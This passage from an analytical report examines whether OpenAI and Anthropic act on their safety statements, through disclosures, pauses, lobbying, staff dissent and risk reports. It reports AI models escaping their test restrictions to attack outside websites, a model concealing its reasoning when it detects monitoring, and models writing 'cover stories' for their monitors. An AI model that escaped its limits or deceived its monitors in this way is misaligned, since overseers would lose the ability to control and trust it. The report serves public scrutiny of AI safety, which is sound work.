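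In its update of 28 July, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified any other activity as severe or extensive as the attack on Hugging Face. That may have been literally true, since the wiki was a much smaller target, but it was selective disclosure if the company's leaders already knew about the wiki. The researchers who found the edits believe that OpenAI employees knew by June, because the activity stopped after visitors connected with the company looked at the site. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the edits. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders had found a dozen more affected websites.

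### Questions from Congress

US Representatives Greg Casar and Pat Ryan had asked OpenAI about such incidents on 10 August. The company replied three weeks later, mostly by referring them to material it had already published. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and listed the questions it had left open, including how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its permitted limits and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

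Reuters reported the wiki incident two days after that letter. Its sources said OpenAI officials knew about the wiki when the company sent its reply. If so, a full answer would have included it. A legislator who asks a direct question has more reason to expect disclosure than someone reading a company blog post.

Some of Casar's other demands were harder to meet. He wanted OpenAI to publish its logs, which might have included stolen passwords and usable attack methods. The company could have shown those parts privately to investigators and published the rest. He also asked whether it would commit to safeguards guaranteed to prevent a recurrence. Nobody can honestly promise that, so a frank reply would have been no, with an estimate of the remaining risk.

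Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI seven questions on 9 September and gave it until 24 September to answer. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which models had escaped their restrictions, and for the date OpenAI learned that the models were using other websites. He asked whether the company had refused the outside reviewers anything they requested, and why it had released Astra, which it admitted was harder to monitor, only weeks after the attack. His last question asked when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

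Most of these questions can be answered with dates, counts or a yes or no, which would be of little use to an attacker. But a letter from a single legislator has no legal force. In September Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won a House majority in November.

### Pauses and releases

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company estimated that its new monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

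*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest risk level in its safety policy. The policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI was therefore partly keeping a promise, which counts in its favour but doesn't show that it would slow down without a prior commitment.

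OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the pause. The release need not contradict the pause, because a pause is meant to allow time to add safeguards, and the company had added some. But outsiders could not tell whether two weeks had been enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now* suspected that the company was using safety to cover for disappointing finances, but offered no evidence.

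Anthropic's conduct also fell short of its most cautious statements. It released two powerful new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same month that it called for a way to pause. Both were off the market for several weeks that summer because the government ordered it. The releases were at least consistent with Anthropic's stated position, since it had already dropped its commitment to pause and said it would not stop alone.

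### Lobbying and political money

A company's lobbying shows how seriously it takes its own warnings about AI better than its product releases do. It can say that competition forces it to release models, but it can't use that excuse for opposing rules that would also bind its rivals.

OpenAI's lobbying changed considerably in a year. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California's governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. In April 2026 the company supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. In June, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI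 governance* (2026), it proposed that the federal government test the most capable models before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them.

By mid-July OpenAI was supporting a different approach in Illinois that included mandatory outside audits. Nathan Calvin, a frequent critic of the company, said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law. Then, three days after Pachocki's essay, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) called for mandatory national rules. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI backed four California bills the same day, including one on independent safety assessments and another on standards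 for auditors.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who has campaigned for AI regulation, wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The company may have changed its mind if those efforts came before the summer, but if they continued after it endorsed audits in Illinois, it was supporting audits in one state while opposing them in others.

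Bores has his own reasons to distrust OpenAI. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against him when he ran for Congress. Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, but the group opposes the kind of state laws OpenAI now says it supports. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards. The donation matches what Amodei says in public, though it also gives Anthropic influence over how legislators write the rules.

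| Statement | Date (2026) | Matching action | Conflicting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic called for a pause that companies could verify. | June | It published a legislative proposal on testing models. | It had dropped its own commitment to pause, and brought out two powerful models that month. |
| OpenAI promised to share more about the Hugging Face incident. | 21 July | It published a technical report and admitted outside reviewers. | It did not disclose the wiki incident until Reuters reported it. |
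| OpenAI endorsed "Pacing the Frontier". | Late July | It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold. | It released Astra, which was harder to monitor, in September. |
| Pachocki called for binding safety standards and voluntary slowdowns. | 6 September | OpenAI backed national rules and California bills on outside assessment. | OpenAI still aims its research at AI that improves itself. Bores accuses it of fighting audits in several states. |
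| Bessent said that America can't pause. | 8 September | The administration largely resisted binding rules. | It had held back new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. |

### Sincerity and self-interest

A mismatch between words and conduct is evidence of insincerity only if a sincere person would have acted differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks it 50% likely that an executive means a warning. If 90% of sincere executives and all insincere ones would keep releasing models, learning of another release should lower that estimate only to about 47%. If 20% of sincere executives and 70% of insincere ones would let their lobbyists fight outside audits, learning that a company had done so should lower the estimate from 50% to about 22%.

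A company that sincerely favours audits might oppose an audit bill because it is badly drafted, and one that doesn't might support a bill because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Fortune (2026) raised the second possibility when OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. OpenAI supported audits in Illinois before the public knew about its part in the Hugging Face attack, which is some evidence against a purely cynical explanation for its change of position. But the company was also losing its campaign for industry-friendly federal legislation, so it may have settled for the state laws it could get.

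Pachocki directs research and Lehane directs lobbying, so either could be sincere even if the other's department acts inconsistently with what he says. Altman is in charge of both, so outsiders can learn more about him than about Pachocki from a conflict between the two.

Commercial interest could explain some of the pattern. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Star, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares when they called for rules. They were also ahead, and a coordinated slowdown might preserve their lead. Zuckerberg, whose company was behind, opposed one, and Huang would sell fewer chips if everyone slowed down. A more innocent explanation may also fit, which is that the developers with the strongest models see alarming behaviour first. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of commercial motives has equal reason to discount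 Huang's reassurances.

Voluntary sacrifices by a company would be better evidence. OpenAI's two-week pause partly qualifies because it delayed research and used expensive staff time, although the company's own policy already called for a pause. "Pacing the Frontier" required very little sacrifice from its corporate endorsers, since it left the next step to the federal government. On 3 September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to coordinate among themselves (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Competition law may limit what the companies can agree on, but each can still publish its own terms. Pachocki could start by stating how unreliable OpenAI's monitoring would have to become before the company withheld further scaling.

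## Accounts from employees, and protection for those who disagree

Outsiders can compare a company's public statements with its releases and its lobbying. Employees also know who objected beforehand and how the executives replied. Whether they tell anyone depends partly on what they would lose by doing so, and until 2024 OpenAI set out some of those losses in a contract.

### Equity in return for silence

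OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that can be worth far more than their salaries. Until May 2024 it asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

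Altman replied that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Piper then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Whether OpenAI would have carried out the threat hardly matters, because the departing employees who signed under it never found out.

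OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms. Altman later said it did so because it wanted employees to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In July 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

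Secret agreements like these also mislead people who have never heard of them. Before May 2024, someone who noticed that few former OpenAI employees criticised the company might have taken this as mildly good news, without knowing that some of them were silent because of a contract.

Staff had other reasons for caution. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish. An anonymous former employee gave Transformer a very similar account, though it is impossible to tell whether this was a different person.

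### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published the letter that Burga covered, which became known as the "right to warn" letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers reports of illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI break no law. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

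1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding equity and other earned benefits.
2. To provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. To support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
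4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the fourth principle. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that leaks from frontier developers can themselves be dangerous. He had a point, because an employee who is wrong about a risk can't take back a published attack method. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use a company's anonymous process if it has an adequate one. A company that dislikes the fourth principle can therefore make it much less important by setting up the anonymous process that the second principle calls for.

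### Criticism from inside Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous three years, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'*, from The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports his accusation that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said that the people building it sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and urged other researchers to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied publicly that he and others there do worry about this, and estimated the risk at more than 10%. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several people still at the company endorsed Coxon's concerns.

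Few companies would tolerate this, and it counts in Anthropic's favour. But Hubinger was taking less of a risk than it might seem. Anthropic's chief executive had already put the chance of civilization ending at about 25%, so an employee who said "more than 10%" wasn't contradicting him. The harsher charge, that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, came from someone who had already left. A current employee publicly opposing a particular release would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

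Curi argues that AI companies tolerate so much dissent because they need to keep their top researchers, who are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Staff told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also cancelled a further $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

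People tend to overestimate their own influence, and OpenAI told Curi that its policies depend on what it observes in its own technology. Her sources close to the companies also said executives had come to think some regulation was inevitable. If the researchers are right, though, their market value protects them, which does little for a programme manager or a junior tester.

### Warnings at OpenAI and xAI

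David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

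He mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

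Readers can assess that argument without trusting Robinson, because the attack on Hugging Face was public. His view that OpenAI's "culture is broken", which he repeated to NPR in Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, is harder to check. Others had made similar complaints. Fortune (2024) quotes Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left that year, as saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct rival, and later critics will have read the earlier ones. Still, similar complaints from people in different jobs, two years apart, are some evidence for Robinson's view.

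A specific warning written before the outcome is known is more convincing. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their tests. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Nobody punished the senders, but their warning made no difference. To judge how bad a mistake this was, an outsider would also need to know how many equally worried emails the executives received about things that never happened.

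Some staff warnings don't seem to reach the board. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Helen Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch from social media. If both accounts are right, nobody had passed those concerns on to the board.

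The most serious allegation of retaliation concerns xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer there, is suing the company. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, after he had repeatedly complained that it was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok, and shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but they give a rare view inside a company that outsiders otherwise know very little about.

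### The October dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI invited to review the Hugging Face incident. Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

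Each of them gave an account of what had happened. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies that the company had given her this access for recruiting and that she had asked IT to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni's work had involved discussions with directors and top executives, and he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them with outsiders.

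The three also denied leaking a story about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor. They said the story had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but OpenAI had never raised it with them or given them a chance to respond.

The day after the dismissed researchers published the letter, OpenAI repeated that they had broken clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the misconduct.

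On 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had reviewed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI regarded Signal as unapproved but said that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

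This somewhat strengthens OpenAI's case. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets has good reason to forbid messages that it can't check afterwards. But people also use disappearing messages because they fear leaks or reprisals. Ilya Sutskever, himself a director, sent his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email. And the company had invited Greenblatt in, so talking to him was not suspicious in itself.

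OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. In a later account, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said OpenAI had been unhappy about a memo he had sent to directors on poor security. The company denied firing him for raising concerns.

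OpenAI has twice dismissed safety researchers who believed they had made their documents safe to share. The researchers may have been careless both times, or the company may have used its secrecy rules against people it found inconvenient. The public evidence fits at least as well with a more mundane explanation, that nobody had clearly written down what safety staff could tell outside experts. Korbak and colleagues say the company was making up its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

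Former colleagues can't tell which explanation is right either, and that is enough to make them nervous. OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish personnel files, but it could let an independent reviewer read the evidence and publish a conclusion, if the three agreed.

In their letter, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to set out how staff may work with outside groups. They feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. By late October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and on 2 November it announced it would bring outside researchers into a new security project. These steps are promising, but they don't meet the request for clear rules on how staff may work with outside groups.

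### Doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills published the broadest recent account of staff opinion, based on more than two dozen sources. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

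Neither company denied that staff had these doubts. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's reply was more forthcoming. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it. The spokesperson also pointed out that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

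More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but it doesn't show how common the doubts are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two companies have 8,000 employees in total. A reporter would hear from 24 of them if 2% had serious doubts and 15% of those talked, or if half had serious doubts and only 0.6% of those talked. The count also includes some people outside the companies. The sources' descriptions of what the models did are more useful than the word "many", because auditors could check them against test records.

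### Where a complaint goes

Employees who don't want to resign or call a reporter need another way to raise an objection. The table compares company procedures with three from the US government. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has two of the three, for its own engineers. The State Department created the third, its dissent channel, in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagreed with foreign policy.

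| Procedure | Who receives the objection | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Typical company hotline | An outside contractor, which passes it to the company's legal or compliance staff without the caller's name | Staff investigate, and can send the caller questions through the contractor. |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, October 2024 version | The executive in charge of the policy, or directors if the complaint is about that executive | The company investigates, corrects any breach and tells the board about serious cases. |
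| NRC non-concurrence | The official who is about to sign the disputed document | The objection travels with the document, and the official answers it in writing. |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A programme manager, then the head of the office responsible | A panel, including a member the employee proposed, investigates. The office head decides, and the employee can appeal. |
| State Department dissent channel | The department's policy planners, who pass it to the secretary of state and other senior officials | The planners acknowledge it within two working days and normally send a full reply within 30 to 60. |

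OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing the policy lets staff see who will read a report before they make one, and lets outsiders see whether complaints about the chief executive go to someone who works for the chief executive.

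NAVEX, which runs hotlines for thousands of organisations, finds that investigators typically confirm somewhat more than 40% of reports. Most of these reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or conflicts of interest, so the figure is weak evidence about disputes over a model's safety. There seems to be no public count of how often a hotline report has changed an AI company's decision. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million hotline reports at American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them, probably because staff use a hotline more when they trust it. A low number of reports is therefore not necessarily a good sign.

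Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result, a report about it narrows the suspects to four, even if the contractor removes the employee's name.

Under formal dissent procedures, by contrast, the employee usually signs the objection, and the organisation promises to answer it and not to retaliate. In July 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed a differing professional opinion. He argued that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that it should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment would survive. The NRC rejected his argument ten months later and his appeal in September 2014. But the case file became public, so other engineers could read both his argument and the NRC's reply.

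A success rate for this procedure would be hard to interpret, because a panel can reject an engineer's main claim and still recommend smaller changes. The State Department's dissent channel has a reputation for rarely changing policy. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, 23 staff at the US embassy there used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, read the cable, and the department said it was already taking some of the steps they recommended.

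Congress then demanded the cable. Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop using the channel if their words might become public. Alan Greenspan had made a similar argument about the Fed's transcripts. Blinken eventually let members of the responsible committee read the cable in private. An AI company could make the same compromise by showing signed objections to its directors and a third-party auditor without publishing them.

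Rules against retaliation protect dissenters only if leaders apply them. When about a thousand diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to oppose President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they should either get with the programme or go.

For decisions about releases, AI companies would do best to copy the NRC's non-concurrence procedure. A ten-month panel would finish too late for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. Under a similar procedure, the people approving a launch would have to receive any written objection along with management's answer. This need not delay the launch if the answer is good. It would also have given the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about security a right to a written reply. A slower panel would suit questions that last longer than one product, such as whether to keep training models whose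 reasoning nobody can monitor.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign in public or talk to reporters are more critical than the average employee, since those with fewer complaints would probably stay quiet. Some join competitors, and some leave for reasons that have little to do with the safety of the models. For example, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned shortly after the company announced an agreement with the US Defense Department, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Crisis Grows After Robotics Exec Exit and Lawsuit*. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how worried the staff are.

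Former employees usually have a financial reason to stay silent, even without an exit agreement. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit their views to the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. His criticism is more credible because it could cost him money, and other former employees in his position presumably decided to say nothing.

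Current employees have the same financial interest, and can also lose their jobs. But many joined because they believe in what the company is doing, so it would be wrong to assume that they are all hiding doubts. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI endorsed that statement, so signing was fairly safe and shows little about whether staff would oppose the company.

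A survey could help to show whether employees who raise no objections are content or afraid. Nobody seems to have published a survey of a representative sample of staff at frontier AI developers on whether they can object to a release without damaging their careers. The inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has surveyed its employees on similar questions every few years.

An AI company would need to publish the response rate of a staff survey along with the answers. Suppose that 30% of a company's staff reply and 80% of those say they feel free to speak. The true figure for the whole staff could be anywhere from 24%, if everyone who didn't reply is afraid, to 94%, if none of them is. Fear could keep people from replying, especially if they suspect that the company can trace their answers, so an outside body should run the survey and hold the data. That body should ask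 people how they feel, but also whether they disagreed with a safety decision in the past year, whom they told, and what happened next.

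## What companies publish about their own limits, and what outside reviewers find

Outsiders know little about what staff privately think of their companies' safety decisions, but the companies publish hundreds of pages about their models. A system card comes out with each new model, while a risk report covers a company's most capable models together, including some it hasn't released.

The length of a company's report is a weaker sign of candour than whether the company discloses unwelcome results, how sure it claims to be, and whether it says who disagreed.

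### Faults, doubts and missing objections

On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI admitted that the model was harder to monitor. It also reported signs that Astra concealed its thinking when it detected monitoring, as Blumenthal noted in his letter to the company. Few companies admit such problems with a product on the day they launch it. But developers usually present such findings as the whole company's view, so readers couldn't tell whether anyone at OpenAI had argued against the release.

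Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from the same month, includes a short evaluation by METR, one of the two nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR (2026) assessed how much the model could contribute to AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses all this and calls the assessment preliminary. An evaluator in this position can notice when a company draws the wrong conclusion from its scores, but is unlikely to notice if the company left out a bad result.

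Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more ambitious. One long chapter covers misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that its models have severe misalignment that runs through all of their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. It gives four arguments for this. It says that its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely", while its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it trained the current models each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

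Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds and each argument cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a quarter. One argument would lower the probability to 20%, and four independent arguments would lower it to about 0.4%. If all four had the same blind spot, the true figure could still be close to 20%. Anthropic's list of limitations includes a possible blind spot of this kind, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also says that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company thinks, and that their abilities or inclinations could change suddenly as they grow.

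Anthropic also became less reassuring between its February and August reports. It raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because models now score so well on its best tests that the tests can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

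The most embarrassing disclosures in the August report concern Anthropic's own mistakes. The company uses separate filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic took eleven months to notice. Anyone who relied on its earlier descriptions of the filters was misled, though apparently nobody at the company knew the filters were missing.

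Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions by the company. Anthropic had exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which weakens the safeguard that OpenAI's chief scientist described. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. Mowshowitz is often critical of Anthropic, but credits it with volunteering alarming facts that it could have kept quiet.

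Anthropic has been less consistent about publishing internal disagreement. In October 2025 it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), alongside an internal review by two employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, and an outside review by METR. Readers could compare the company's argument with the opinions of employees whose job was to criticise it.

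Publishing internal reviews does not seem to have become routine. Anthropic gave METR its internal review of the February 2026 risk report as non-public material, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR also saw a draft of another internal review for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's current rules require it to ask staff for criticism of each risk report and to pass their comments to the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The rules don't require it to publish the comments.

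The August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude may well catch errors, but it is the subject of the assessment, so its approval is worth less than a sceptical employee's. No other frontier developer is known for publishing its internal reviewers' objections.

### Fewer promises to act and more promises to publish

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs how it develops stronger models. It introduced regular risk reports and gave up some of its promises to act. The current version of the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July.

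Under the earlier versions, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic withdrew its earlier commitment even though it concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

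| Subject | Earlier versions | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and releasing dangerous models | Anthropic would do neither without adequate safeguards. | It promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic set required safeguards in advance, grouped into safety levels. | It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety, and sets itself public goals that it can revise. |
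| Account of the risks | It reported on models' capabilities and safeguards, and published overviews. | It publishes a risk report every three to six months, with an overall rating and an explanation of why the benefits justify the risk. |
| Withheld material | It had no rule about announcing redactions. | It discloses each redaction and tries to give a brief reason. |
| Outside review | It sought expert input on its assessments. | It must obtain a published review in some cases, and the trust can ask for a review at any time. |

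Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. In other cases it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. These terms resemble the conditional pledges that safety advocates asked for in 2023. But Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

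Anthropic's new disclosure rules require it to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it justifies going ahead largely because others would do so anyway, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and what it has done to encourage regulation. In that case, the board and the trust must approve the report, which the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy can normally approve themselves.

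Other rules leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. It chooses its own goals and grades its own progress towards them. According to the updates to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic announced in April that it had met its goal of launching ambitious security research. It had done so by "selecting and beginning work on two projects". It replaced that goal with more detailed ones, which should be harder to meet with so little work.

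The trust can require an outside review of any report, though that review may stay private. Otherwise, a review is required only if the models in a report can automate AI research and the published version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model meets the first condition. Either the model must be able to replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or the overall pace of AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if models normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement.

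In July Anthropic clarified that a model crosses the threshold only if progress actually speeds up. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace but AI tools kept it steady, the tools would have doubled the speed of research, yet the model would not have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress doesn't suggest a runaway process. But the definition also determines when outside review is guaranteed. So far the company has invited more review than its rules require.

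*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the changes and how other companies react. Eleven other companies adopted similar policies after Anthropic published its first in 2023, so they may also copy the weaker version.

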